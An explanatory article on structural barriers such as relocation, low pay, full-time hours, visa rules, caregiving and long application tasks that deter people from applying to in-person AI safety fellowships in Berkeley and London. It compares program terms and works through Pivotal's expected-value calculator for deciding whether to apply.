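# Structural barriers to applying for in-person AI safety research programs

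## In-person AI safety programs and the barriers to applying

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In-person AI safety programs are fellowships, residencies and bootcamps that bring people into this work and expect them to work from a set office throughout. Many of the main ones run full-time for one to five months in Berkeley, California, or in London. Some people who could do the research cannot easily accept those terms, including carers, people without savings, people who live far from either city, and mid-career applicants (those with roughly ten or more years of work in another field).

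According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Much of that growth came from deliberate recruitment and training.

### What a participant does

The most common kind of program is the fellowship, a fixed term of supervised research that usually lasts about three months. A mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises one or more fellows, and a cohort is the group of fellows who take part together. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a large fellowship with offices in both cities. Each fellow there joins a "stream", a research agenda led by one or more mentors. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the fellow spends 12 weeks on a research project, meets the mentor for at least an hour a week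 and usually also sees a research manager, a staff member who tracks progress and helps with obstacles. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway and present their results at a final symposium. Those with a strong project and a mentor's endorsement can continue for another six to twelve months.

Other fellowships have a similar structure. Pivotal, a nine-week program in London, gives each fellow an outside mentor, a research manager and a cohort of about 25 peers. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is a similar three-month program for AI governance research. Bootcamps are closer to courses. ARENA, for example, spends a month teaching the programming skills that many mentors expect. Residencies mainly offer a place to work among other researchers. For example, Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, invites people who already work full time on AI safety to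 spend time in its building.

Fellowships usually produce a piece of writing. The 2026 guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* ranks a forum post or preprint lowest in career value, a paper at a machine learning conference higher, and a paper at one of the top conferences highest. A first author gains more than a later one. The guide also describes a rough progression in which people begin with short online courses, go on to part-time, unpaid online fellowships that they can combine with a job, and then apply to full-time, paid, on-site fellowships, which it calls "essentially full-time researcher positions". On-site fellows also meet other mentors and researchers in the building, while online fellows deal mostly with their own team. In-person programs are therefore often the last step before a research job, and people who cannot attend one have to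 find another route to such a job.

Figures on what alumni do next partly support this picture. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. Constellation reports a figure of over 80% for the first cohort of its five-month *Astra Fellowship*. At the AI company Anthropic, between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time job offer there, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships and also put the share still in the field at roughly 80%. Clay warns that this figure is only a rough indication, since it rests on quick personal judgements about who counted as working in AI safety, and the data cover only people who had listed their fellowship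 on LinkedIn.

These figures show that fellowships are a well-used route into the field, but not how many fellows would have found such work anyway or how much a person loses by missing a fellowship. Selective programs choose people who were already likely to succeed, so a high placement rate is partly a result of selection.

### How Berkeley and London became the usual places

A hub is a city where AI safety organisations and programs cluster. Berkeley and the surrounding San Francisco Bay Area became one long before the training programs existed. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, partly for closer contact with donors, according to its announcement, quoted in Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*. By 2022 Berkeley also had Redwood Research, the Center for Applied Rationality and the university's own centre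 for AI safety, CHAI. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (2022), written for newcomers from the effective altruism movement, attributes this concentration to "founders' effects" and, half-jokingly, "funder's effects", meaning that organisations settled where earlier ones and their backers already were. The leading AI companies were also nearby. Much of the community's work took place in two shared offices, which admitted only members and their guests.

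From about 2016, people disagreed about whether newcomers should move to the Bay Area. Supporters could cite a 2017 report by the Center for Applied Rationality, which found that having moved there because of the centre was among the strongest predictors of a participant's expected impact. This is weak evidence for moving, because the people who moved were probably the most committed to begin with. Critics described newcomers who were lonely and competed for the time of a few well-connected people.

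MATS made a stay in Berkeley part of its training program. It began in late 2021 as a small trial by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. Participants were paid to work ten hours a week for six weeks, and SERI found them by asking the teachers of an introductory course to suggest promising people. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the program grew to 31 fellows and seven mentors that summer, and the fellows spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. In its announcement, SERI argued that scholars who shared housing and offices would develop new ideas together, and it cited collaborations from the first round. Open Philanthropy, which funded the program, listed connecting scholars with the Berkeley research community among the program's aims in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

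London followed in September 2023, when the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared research centre. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing the city in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*. All the major AI companies had offices there, the British government was close by and interested, and immigration rules were easier than in the United States. London also had many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners or family. The London hub was therefore partly a response to a barrier in the Bay Area. LISA has since housed programs including MATS, ARENA, Pivotal, LASR and PIBBSS. This gave people who live near London a program close to home, while most others gained a second city they could move to.

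AI safety programs still prefer in-person participation, although the community where that preference began is no longer small. MATS considers requests for remote participation case by case but strongly encourages fellows to attend in person, because it sees daily contact with the cohort and other researchers as much of the experience. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* does not allow remote participation, for a similar reason.

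### Structural barriers and selection on ability

A structural barrier is a feature of a program or its application process that deters or excludes people for reasons other than their ability to do the research. For example, a program's location is a structural barrier if a capable applicant drops out because it is 9,000 kilometres from a dependent parent. Rejecting an applicant because their research proposal is weak is selection on ability.

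The founders of MATS made a similar distinction. In 2022 SERI wrote that many potential researchers had talent but lacked contacts through whom to find a mentor, peers with whom to discuss research, financial stability, or a tolerance for risk. A funded summer in Berkeley was meant to address this by providing a mentor, a cohort, money and a place to live. This removes several barriers for people who can leave home, but the need to relocate is an added barrier for those who can't.

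Some good applicants miss out because of the selection process itself rather than a structural barrier. In 2022, mentors' time was the scarce resource, and SERI preferred to risk rejecting a strong participant rather than admitting a weak one. Other cases involve both selection and structural barriers. A long coding test selects for ability, but the hours it takes are a structural barrier for some equally skilled people who do not have a free evening or weekend.

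A program should not necessarily drop a requirement because it is a barrier. Working in person may improve the research enough to justify losing the people who can't attend, and programs cannot change some requirements, such as visa conditions.

### Where a barrier can act

A barrier can act at four points. The earliest is self-selection, when a person reads the program's terms and decides not to apply before having any contact with the program.

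Others start an application but abandon it, and may do so at any stage because they run out of time or patience. The general form for the autumn 2026 MATS program took one to two hours, and applicants who advanced then faced some mix of interviews, coding tests and work tests (timed or take-home tasks).

People can be ineligible because of a single rule, such as a minimum age, or because of two rules combined. For example, MATS can halve the weekly hours for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities, but not for those who come to Berkeley on a J-1 (US exchange-visitor) visa. A carer who needs both that visa and shorter hours would have to take part from Britain or remotely.

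Finally, a successful applicant may decline the offer, perhaps because an employer has refused leave or a partner cannot move.

The same barrier can stop different people at different stages of the application process. One parent might decide not to apply after reading that a program is in person. Another might apply hoping for an exception, then decline the offer when the program doesn't grant one. A program that counted only declined offers would miss the first parent.

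The main difficulty in studying these barriers is that no program has a record of the people who never applied. Programs can count declined offers and ineligible applicants, as well as abandoned applications if their software saves unfinished forms. These counts make up much of the selection funnel, the number of people left at each stage from application to offer.

Suppose that 5% of a program's applicants are carers. If carers are also 5% of the people able to do the research and interested in it, they apply at the same rate as everyone else. If they are 20% of that wider group, they apply at only about a fifth of the rate of other people. The program's records would be the same in both cases, because they cover only applicants and nobody has counted the wider group.

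Surveys can only partly fill the gap. There is no list of non-applicants to sample from, and a call for responses on a forum or in a newsletter reaches people who already follow the field. The answers are also hard to interpret. Someone who blames the move to Berkeley might, even without that barrier, have stayed away for other reasons or applied and been rejected. If the program has a fixed number of places, a person who would have been accepted would have displaced someone else. The loss to research is then the difference between what the two would have contributed, which could be large or close to nothing.

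### Six barriers

Six barriers come up most often:

- Relocation requires a participant to live in another city, and often another country, for weeks or months.
- Low or no pay shuts out people who cannot live on a stipend, a fixed payment for living costs that usually comes without the benefits or security of a job, or who would have to work for nothing.
- Full-time hours force most people with a job to leave it or to negotiate a long absence.
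- Time zones put interviews, timed tests and online meetings in the middle of the night for some people far from the hubs.
- Caregiving ties people to a place and a daily timetable that they cannot suspend for a season.
- Long application tasks use up evenings, leave days or paid hours, with a high chance of nothing in return.

Caregiving is the only barrier that is not a condition set by programs, but it makes the other five harder to manage. Time zones matter most to remote participants, so a program that stops requiring relocation may face time-zone problems for the first time.

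### Kinds of evidence

The programs' published rules are the firmest evidence of barriers to applying, and also the most limited. They show who is formally excluded and what terms everyone else must accept, but not how many people those terms deter. Staff may also be more flexible in practice than the websites suggest.

Cost calculations estimate how the rules affect a particular kind of person in money and hours. They cover the application cost, which is the hours, money and strain of completing the forms and tests, and the opportunity cost, which is whatever the person gives up, such as a salary or another application. A calculation can show that the same stipend is a raise for a student and a steep pay cut for an engineer with a mortgage, but it can't predict what either of them will decide.

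Admission records give actual counts, but only of people who applied. Surveys of former fellows cover an even narrower group, because every respondent has already got past all four points. *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on a 2025 survey with 123 respondents and cautions that they were disproportionately engaged and successful.

Interviews and first-person accounts are the only direct source of information about people who did not apply. They help explain how a barrier works, for instance how a visa problem and a family obligation combine, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because the samples are small and people with a grievance may be more willing to speak.

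Economists and other social scientists have studied similar terms in ordinary jobs, universities and scientific careers, often with far larger samples and sometimes with experiments that change one term at a time. Their work is therefore stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything from AI safety itself. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to AI safety programs, since a three-month fellowship for highly motivated people is an unusual post.

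Programs with other designs offer the closest thing to a direct test of the effect of these barriers. Some are fully remote or part-time, and hybrid programs combine remote work with a short in-person period or local weekly meetings. Their reports can show who takes part under different terms. However, a program that drops relocation usually also changes its hours, pay and entry standard, so it is hard to tell which change brought in the new participants.

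## What the programs require: place, hours, pay and visas

Eight programs publish enough about their terms to compare. Four of the cohorts in the table below start in January 2027. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a program that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and ARENA held its ninth bootcamp in October and November 2026. Constellation admits new visiting fellows every quarter. The Pivotal terms are for summer 2026 and come from Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. The exception is Pivotal's rule on remote work, which comes from an earlier call, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

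Two programs raised their pay during 2026. LASR Labs, where teams of three or four people write a research paper together, raised its stipend from £11,000 for summer 2026 to £15,000 for winter 2027. The Anthropic Fellows Program paid $3,850 a week to cohorts that started in May and July 2026, and offers $4,615 a week to fellows in its Economics and Policy workstream for January 2027. Safety researchers will probably receive the higher figure too, but this isn't certain because Anthropic's announcement gives no stipend for them and refers them to the job posting.

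| Program and cohort | Place | Length | Weekly hours | Pay | Housing and travel | Visa help | Remote or part-time exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | 40 | $1,600 a week | Both, plus weekday lunch and dinner | J-1 for Berkeley; none for London | Remote case by case; 20 hours for exceptionally strong candidates, but not in the US on a J-1 |
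| Constellation's Astra, autumn 2026 | Berkeley; London for UK-based fellows | About 5 months | Full-time | $8,400 a month | None listed | J-1, or work permission on a student visa | Remote "in rare cases" |
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | San Francisco, or remote | 4 months | 40 | $4,615 a week (Economics and Policy) | None listed | None | Remote from the US, UK or Canada; shorter stays case by case |
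| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | London | 13 weeks | Full-time | £15,000 | Flights and food; stipend covers living costs | Support for a UK temporary work visa | None listed |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | London | 9 weeks | Not given | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | Travel, weekday meals, £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London | None listed | Remote in exceptional circumstances |
| ARENA, autumn 2026 | London | 4–5 weeks | Whole program | None | Both, plus meals | Pays visa costs | First week optional for some |
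| GovAI, winter 2027 | London | 12 weeks | Full-time | £12,000 | Travel support, weekday lunch | Sponsors a 3-month work visa | Adjustments for exceptional senior candidates |
| Constellation's Visiting Fellowship | Berkeley | 3–6 months | At least 3 days on site | None | Both, plus weekday lunch and dinner | Guidance | No remote; late arrival or early departure possible |

Some of these terms may soon change. GovAI has already taken applications for its next London round, which runs from June to August 2027.

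### Place, hours and pay

Seven of the eight programs expect people to come to an office in Berkeley or London. The eighth, Anthropic's, accepts remote fellows in three countries. Someone who lives in London could apply to six of the seven office-based programs without having to move, but someone in Manchester, Warsaw or Chicago would have to leave home for at least a month.

According to MATS, a fellow's office depends on the mentor's preference. An applicant who already lives in a hub such as London may therefore have to move, or choose a different mentor, if their chosen mentor wants fellows in Berkeley.

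MATS and Anthropic both set a 40-hour week, while Constellation, LASR Labs and GovAI ask for full-time work without specifying hours. ARENA expects participants to attend the whole bootcamp because each week builds on the one before and the program has only about 30 places. It also sends them about eight hours of reading and exercises beforehand. People who already know the basics of deep learning can skip the first week if they could not otherwise attend, which reduces their time away from five weeks to four.

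The Visiting Fellowship has the lightest timetable. Fellows choose their own hours, have no compulsory activities and need to be in the building only about three days a week. But they must already work full time on AI safety or something closely related, and they continue that work during the fellowship. This suits an established researcher whose employer will let them work from Berkeley, but rules out a nurse or a bank's software engineer who wants to change careers, or a parent who does AI safety research part time.

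The pay figures are hard to compare without the housing column. MATS pays less per week than Astra but provides housing, which Constellation does not list among Astra's benefits. LASR Labs intends its £15,000 to cover the cost of living in London. GovAI calls its £12,000 a salary, and Anthropic gave its 2026 fellows access to benefits that varied by country, so not every program offers just a stipend. These figures don't account for any salary a participant gives up to attend.

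ARENA and the Visiting Fellowship pay no stipend. ARENA says it does not want money to be a barrier, and it covers housing, meals, travel and visa costs. This removes the cost of being in London, but a participant with a mortgage or dependants still has bills at home and may have no income for five weeks. Constellation assumes that visiting fellows have another source of income. It invites those who don't to say so in their application, and may then arrange a paid residency or help them find funding.

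None of the eight programs lists childcare, or housing for a partner or child, among its benefits. Staff might help a parent who asked, but a parent reading the terms would have to assume that "housing" means a room for one person.

The time between an offer and the first day can also exclude people. Pivotal promised decisions by 22 May 2026 for a program that began on 29 June, which left 38 days. LASR Labs sends offers in November for a start on 11 January, which leaves between six and ten weeks. MATS fellows have roughly nine to eleven weeks, and GovAI fellows at least eleven. Students can usually manage any of these, but an employee with a three-month notice period could miss the start of most of them unless their employer released them early. Anyone who needs a visa also has to get it in that time.

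MATS may let fellows arrive late or leave early if they have urgent prior commitments. Anthropic sometimes lets a fellow start outside the usual cohort dates.

### Visa routes into the United States and Britain

"Visa support" can mean sponsoring the visa or arranging a sponsor, paying the fees, or only explaining the process. Constellation offers visiting fellows guidance, while ARENA pays the expenses of getting a visa and does not mention sponsorship. Even full sponsorship does not guarantee a visa, because the government decides whether to grant it.

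The J-1 visa is the main route to Berkeley for people who live outside the United States. A sponsor approved by the US State Department first issues Form DS-2019, which describes the program and how the participant will support themselves. The participant then pays a registration fee, completes an online visa application, pays a visa fee and attends an interview at a US consulate. At the interview, they have to convince an officer that they will leave when the program ends. Some J-1 visitors must afterwards spend two years in their home country before they can get permanent residence or certain US work visas. Whether this rule applies depends on their country, field and source of funding. It matters to anyone who hopes a fellowship will lead to a job in California.

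J-1 holders in Berkeley cannot take part in MATS for 20 hours a week. MATS does not explain why, but a likely reason is that US regulations require J-1 interns and trainees to do at least 32 hours. Other J-1 categories have different rules.

Foreign students at American universities usually hold an F-1 visa and have two other options. Curricular practical training is work that forms part of a degree, and optional practical training is a limited period of work in the student's field, usually after graduation. Constellation accepts both for Astra if the university official responsible for foreign students approves. Curricular training must be full-time, so a student could not use it to do Astra during a normal term of classes.

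The J-1 became harder to get in 2025. In late May the State Department told consulates to stop booking new interviews for student and exchange visas. Bookings resumed in June, but applicants now had to make their social media accounts public for officials to inspect. Also in June, a presidential proclamation barred most nationals of 12 countries, including Iran and Myanmar, from entering the United States, and suspended several kinds of visa, including the J-1, for nationals of seven more. A second proclamation extended the restrictions to nearly 40 countries from 1 January 2026, and Nigerians were among those who lost access to new J-1 visas.

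In September 2025 the State Department also told visa applicants to use a consulate in their country of nationality or residence. Some had previously travelled to a third country with a shorter queue. Programs start only two or three months after making offers, so a long wait for an interview can keep someone from attending, just as a refusal would.

LASR Labs, in London, supports participants through Government Authorised Exchange, a British temporary work route for approved training, research and work-experience schemes. A licensed sponsor issues a certificate of sponsorship. The participant then applies online from abroad, pays a fee, proves their identity and, unless the sponsor vouches for their living costs, shows that they have held £1,270 in savings for 28 days. A decision usually takes about three weeks. The process is generally simpler than for a J-1, but the savings requirement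 could be difficult for someone with little money whose sponsor does not vouch for them.

GovAI sponsors three-month temporary work visas and warns successful applicants that they will have to stay in the country where they apply while they wait for the visa. This is a minor inconvenience for most people, but it could be a serious problem for someone who works in one country and cares for a relative in another.

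Britain's main change to work visas in 2025 left this temporary route open. In July the government raised the skill and salary thresholds for the Skilled Worker visa, which foreign fellows often need to stay for a permanent job. The change affects the value of a London fellowship more than access to it, because a junior research post may no longer pay enough to qualify a fellow for that visa.

### How the rules combine

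Many people can meet each rule on its own but not all of them together. Suppose a software engineer in Bangalore looks after a parent and has 20 hours a week for research. She would need a J-1 visa to join MATS in Berkeley, which would rule out taking part there part-time. MATS allows part-time work from London but provides no visa support there, so she would need to have permission to work in Britain already.

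She could still ask to work part time from home, but she would need a mentor willing to supervise her remotely, and MATS would have to judge her exceptionally strong. Her stipend would fall in proportion to her hours, to $800 a week. If her mentor were in Berkeley, a 9:00 a.m. meeting there would start at 10:30 p.m. in Bangalore for most of the winter program.

MATS also presents London as a fallback for people who have trouble getting a US visa, and says it can probably support them there. This works well for a British citizen whose J-1 arrives late, or for an Iranian researcher who already has the right to work in Britain. But an Iranian researcher in Tehran has no such right, and MATS will not help them get it. Entering Britain as a visitor may not solve the problem either, because visitors generally cannot do paid work there.

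Constellation explicitly limits its London option to Astra fellows based in the UK. An applicant in Lagos who cannot get a J-1 visa would therefore need one of the rare remote places.

Anthropic's program lets some people take part without relocating, but fellows must be in the United States, Britain or Canada throughout and have full-time work authorisation there. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for many of its permanent staff. A mother in Nova Scotia with Canadian citizenship could take part from home, but an equally good researcher living in Nairobi could not. The work authorisation requirement can also exclude people who already live in one of the three countries, such as foreign students in Britain whose visas limit them to 20 hours of work a week in term time.

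The label "remote" is therefore misleading unless a program also states where people may work. Anthropic's policy helps carers, people with mortgages and others who cannot leave home, but only if they live in an eligible country. It does little for people in Africa, Asia or Latin America who live far from the hubs. Employment and tax law may partly explain the restriction, because paying someone in an unfamiliar country can be complicated. But MATS considers remote fellows, which suggests that programs can sometimes manage it.

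Rules can also differ within one organisation. GovAI sponsors visas for its London fellowship but not for its Washington one, which requires an existing right to work in the United States. The Washington program is more flexible about hours. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, researchers at think tanks in the city, government staff and other local professionals in relevant jobs may be able to attend part time for a proportional share of the $21,000 stipend. GovAI may also adjust the pay for someone who could not otherwise take part. An American official with a family in Washington may therefore be able to take part without moving or leaving work, while a foreign official without the right to work in the United States would have to leave work for three months and go to London.

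### Exceptions on request

Most of the flexibility in the table comes from exceptions rather than from rules that apply to everyone. Someone has to ask for an exception, and a staff member or mentor has to agree to it. The programs differ in how clearly they explain these exceptions.

GovAI gives the most detailed instructions for requesting different terms. It acknowledges that the terms of its London fellowship may be an obstacle for senior professionals and academics, and asks those with exceptional profiles to email a CV and a short explanation of the changes they would need. This is one of the few provisions aimed directly at mid-career applicants. Anthropic tells people who cannot stay for the full four months to apply anyway and note their constraints on the form. Constellation does not define the "rare cases" in which an Astra fellow may work remotely, nor does Pivotal define "exceptional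 circumstances."

Applicants may also get different impressions depending on which MATS document they read. In its FAQ, MATS says that remote participation depends mainly on the mentor, that many mentors are open to it, and that family obligations are a good reason to ask. In its public announcement for the same cohort, MATS describes it as a possibility for "exceptional candidates". A father who read only the announcement could reasonably conclude that his circumstances were irrelevant and that he had to be better than the other applicants. He also wouldn't learn that he could ask to halve his hours, an option mentioned only in the FAQ.

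People with contacts in the field are more likely to know how programs apply such phrases in practice. A former fellow can tell a friend which mentors supervise remotely, or that a program has made an exception before, while someone in a city with no AI safety community has only the website to go on. Constellation encourages Astra applicants to include a referee from its own network where possible, so the people most likely to hear about informal exceptions may also have an advantage in selection.

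Applicants may also feel that asking for different hours or a different location is risky. Häberli and colleagues put Pivotal's usual acceptance rate at around 3%, and an applicant facing those odds may not want to give reviewers a reason to hesitate. None of the eight programs promises in its terms that such a request won't affect selection. At MATS, mentors rank applicants and also have a say in remote work, so it would be hard to keep the two decisions separate. Whether these requests reduce applicants' chances is unknown.

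Applicants often cannot learn whether they will get an exception until a mentor takes an interest in them, which may be after several rounds of tests. Emailing GovAI could avoid this problem if staff reply before the deadline. Without an early answer, a carer has to do the same work as everyone else for a place they may be unable to accept.

Some exceptions, such as the one MATS makes for reduced hours, also require applicants to meet a higher standard. If two applicants are both just good enough to be admitted, the one who can work 40 hours a week gets a place and the one who can work only 20 does not. A program with few mentors could reasonably expect more from part-time fellows, who may need almost as much of a mentor's time as full-time ones and will probably finish less research in 12 weeks. But the higher standard means the exception helps only outstanding carers, not those who would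 just qualify for a full-time place.

Making exceptions automatic would also have drawbacks. If half of a cohort worked from home, those who came to the office would meet fewer people, and mentors who dislike remote supervision might stop taking part. Deciding case by case lets a program help a few people without changing the experience for everyone else, but it favours applicants who know about the exceptions and are confident enough to ask.

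After the first 12 weeks, MATS fellows who win a place in its 6- to 12-month extension can work remotely if their mentor endorses it, although MATS prefers them to use an office. Someone who cannot spend those 12 weeks in Berkeley or London may therefore miss a much longer period of funded work that they could have done from home.

### What the terms cannot show

The programs' terms do not show how many people they deter, and the number is hardest to guess when a term is difficult but possible to meet. For example, five weeks without pay might deter almost every parent with a mortgage, or only a few who have no savings and no working partner.

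The programs also do not state in their terms how many exceptions they grant. Ten approvals to work 20 hours a week at MATS, for example, would mean the policy was generous to those who ask if only ten people had asked, but would suggest that the full-time rule was nearly absolute if 200 had.

Changes in program terms could provide a rough test of whether those terms deter applicants. LASR Labs raised its stipend by more than a third between two cohorts in 2026, and Anthropic listed workspaces in Berkeley and London for its mid-2026 fellows but only San Francisco in the Economics and Policy posting for January 2027. If LASR Labs received more applications from people with children or long careers after the raise, for example, that would be some evidence that the lower stipend had kept them away. The evidence would be weak, because interest in AI safety is growing and programs also change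 their advertising, mentors and research topics between cohorts.

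## What it costs to apply and to attend

Whether a program's terms deter people depends partly on what they would have to give up. Pivotal, the nine-week London fellowship, published a method for working this out in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, with an online calculator. Pivotal worried that promising people were ruling themselves out after seeing its low acceptance rate, and it wanted to warn the smaller number for whom applying would be a poor use of time.

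### Pivotal's calculator

The calculator treats an application as a bet, in which someone stakes a few hours on a small chance of a place:

expected value = p × (F + V − C) + £10 − h × w

The expected value is the average gain or loss per application if the same person could make the same bet many times. The other terms are:

- p is the chance of getting a place. Pivotal estimates that about 3.5% of applicants succeed.
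- F is the financial value of the fellowship, which is the stipend of £6,000 (£8,000 for senior fellows) plus about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals.
- V is the intangible value, meaning whatever the mentorship, contacts, career benefits and expected good to the world are worth to the applicant.
- C is the income, or other value, that the applicant would otherwise have had during the fellowship.
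- £10 is a small fixed allowance for what an applicant learns even from a rejection.
- h is the number of hours the application takes, which Pivotal put at two to four, and w is what an hour is worth to the applicant.

Pivotal illustrates this with two fictional people. One is an undergraduate who would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work during the fellowship, values its intangible benefits at £8,000 and estimates a 2% chance of getting a place. The application takes four hours, valued at £20 an hour. The expected value of applying is therefore 0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) + £10 − £80 = £180.

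The other is an early-career professional with a 10% chance, who would give up £16,000 and values the intangible benefits at £10,000. If the application takes three hours, valued at £60 an hour, its expected value is 0.10 × (£7,500 + £10,000 − £16,000) + £10 − £180, a loss of £20. If it takes two hours, the expected gain is £40. With a senior fellow's stipend, a three-hour application has an expected gain of £180.

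The professional is five times as likely as the undergraduate to get a place and values the experience more, but still does worse because of the lost salary. Earning £16,000 in nine weeks is equivalent to about £92,000 a year, which is high for someone early in a career. Someone on a more typical wage would lose less by attending.

By the same formula, applying is worthwhile if someone's chance of getting a place is higher than the cost of applying divided by the gain from a place, or (h × w − £10) ÷ (F + V − C). This break-even chance is about 0.6% for the undergraduate and 11% for the professional with a three-hour application.

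### A parent's calculation

Neither person in Pivotal's examples has children or a second set of bills. A hypothetical parent earning about £69,000 a year would give up £12,000 of salary to attend and pay £3,000 for extra childcare and a second home. The fellowship is worth £7,500 to them financially and £10,000 in intangible benefits. They value their time at £40 an hour and need four hours to apply.

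A place would leave this parent £2,500 better off, and applying costs £150 after the £10 allowance. To break even on average, the parent would need a 6% chance of a place, well above Pivotal's 3.5% acceptance rate. The table compares the parent with Pivotal's two examples and shows how two possible changes would affect the results. Figures in the last column use the average chance of a place for everyone and are rounded to the nearest £10.

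| Applicant | Gain from a place | Cost of applying, less £10 | Break-even chance | Expected value at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, 4 hours | £12,500 | £70 | 0.6% | +£370 |
| Professional, 3 hours | £1,500 | £170 | 11.3% | −£120 |
| Professional, 2 hours | £1,500 | £110 | 7.3% | −£60 |
| Parent, 4 hours | £2,500 | £150 | 6.0% | −£60 |
| Parent, 4 hours, with the £3,000 covered | £5,500 | £150 | 2.7% | +£40 |
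| Parent, 2 hours | £2,500 | £70 | 2.8% | +£20 |

Covering the parent's extra £3,000 and halving the form have almost the same effect on the decision to apply. The program would pay the £3,000 only for parents who take up a place, whereas a shorter form would give reviewers less information about every applicant.

A shorter form doesn't help people who would be worse off attending. If the parent's lost salary were £15,000 instead of £12,000, a place would leave them £500 worse off, and they would do better to decline it. Their only reason to apply would be the £10 worth of information, which at £40 an hour justifies spending at most 15 minutes on the form. Better odds of getting in would not help either, because they would do better to decline even a guaranteed place. To help people in this position, a program first has to pay more or reduce the cost of attending.

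These results depend heavily on the intangible value, which is also the hardest number to estimate. If the parent valued the intangible benefits at £7,500, the gain from a place would disappear. At £20,000, the break-even chance would be only 1.2%. Pivotal encourages people who consider AI safety the most pressing problem to value their contribution highly, perhaps at tens of thousands of "moral pounds", although it also warns against treating one fellowship as the only route to a useful career. Someone who uses such a high figure will nearly always find that they should apply. The figure should also account for the person who would otherwise have had the place.

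### How long applications take

Pivotal's formula requires an estimate of the hours, and programs differ in how much they disclose about theirs. The table lists the stages that seven programs describe.

| Program | First stage | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | Under an hour for most people, plus 15–30 minutes per mentor | Short video interview, work task set by the mentor, personal interview |
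| MATS, winter 2027 | "A few hours", including a 20-minute reasoning test | For empirical research, one or two assessments (the coding one takes 3–5 hours); then questions from each stream, and often interviews and work tests |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | Written application, then a reasoning test of about 20 minutes for some | Paid remote work test; interview and reference checks |
| Constellation's Astra, autumn 2026 | CV and at least two references | Coding test and reference check, work tests, interview |
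| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 | Application and reference check | Technical assessments and interviews, research discussion |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | Application form | Skills assessment, interview |
| ARENA, autumn 2026 | Application form | Online interview |

Forms can also get longer from one round to the next. MATS (2026) shortened its form for the summer 2026 program, and most people finished it in one to two hours. For winter 2027, applicants had to write two answers of roughly 200 to 600 words each, take the reasoning test, and answer up to three more questions for some research tracks. Those who reached the next stage could apply to any number of streams, each with its own questions. Applying to more streams probably improves the odds, so people with plenty of spare time have an advantage even though the rules are the same for everyone.

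Official estimates of how long an application takes may be too low, because organisers assume that people will write quickly, while applicants who badly want a place have good reason to take longer. ARENA estimated that the form for its fifth bootcamp would take 60 to 90 minutes, but said that this was rough and might be wrong. Below the announcement of ARENA's sixth bootcamp, one applicant posted a log of filling in the form. Between 12:36 and 1:30 a.m., the applicant finished two answers and began adapting a CV.

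A stream within MATS has the longest application task. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)*, Neel Nanda asked applicants in 2025 to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. They could spend up to two more hours writing a summary. About 32 people then entered a paid five-week online phase, part-time for three weeks and full-time for the last two. Only about eight went on to the 12 weeks in Berkeley. Nanda warned that people with full-time jobs might struggle to make time for the online phase. An employee could need two weeks' leave just to compete for an in-person place.

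One student who applied to seven programs for 2025 and 2026 spent about 60 hours on the applications. The MATS application took 22 hours, including 13 on questions for particular streams, and ended in a rejection. Astra took about 17 hours and ERA, another in-person fellowship, took three and a half, and both made offers. The student saved some time by using the same coding test and referees for MATS and Astra. This is a single case, but it suggests that the published length of a first form can be a small part of the total.

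Later stages add less to the average cost than such totals imply, because only shortlisted applicants, whose chances have improved, reach them. If Pivotal shortlisted 15% of applicants and its later stages took six hours, the average applicant would spend less than an hour on them, and a shortlisted person would have a 23% chance of a place. For the invented parent, that chance is worth about £580 and the extra time £240, so continuing would be worthwhile, though they might not be able to find six hours at short notice.

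GovAI pays candidates for its work test. MATS also pays for the work test that some shortlisted candidates take for its residency, which is separate from the fellowship. Nanda's announcement mentions pay for the online phase but not for the application task. Employers in the field sometimes pay for long tests too. For example, the research group Epoch AI pays job candidates for a skills assessment of five to ten hours, according to its *Our Hiring Process*. Payment makes up for lost earnings, but it doesn't give a carer with no free hours the time to take a test.

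If each applicant spends three hours applying and 3.5% succeed, applicants together spend about 86 hours for every place, and rejected applicants spend all but three of those hours. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications for summer 2026. At one to two hours per form, that is 17 to 35 hours per offer before any tests. One stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, also set a five-hour take-home test. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people completed the test and six received offers from the stream, which is about 73 hours of testing per offer.

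### What the formula leaves out

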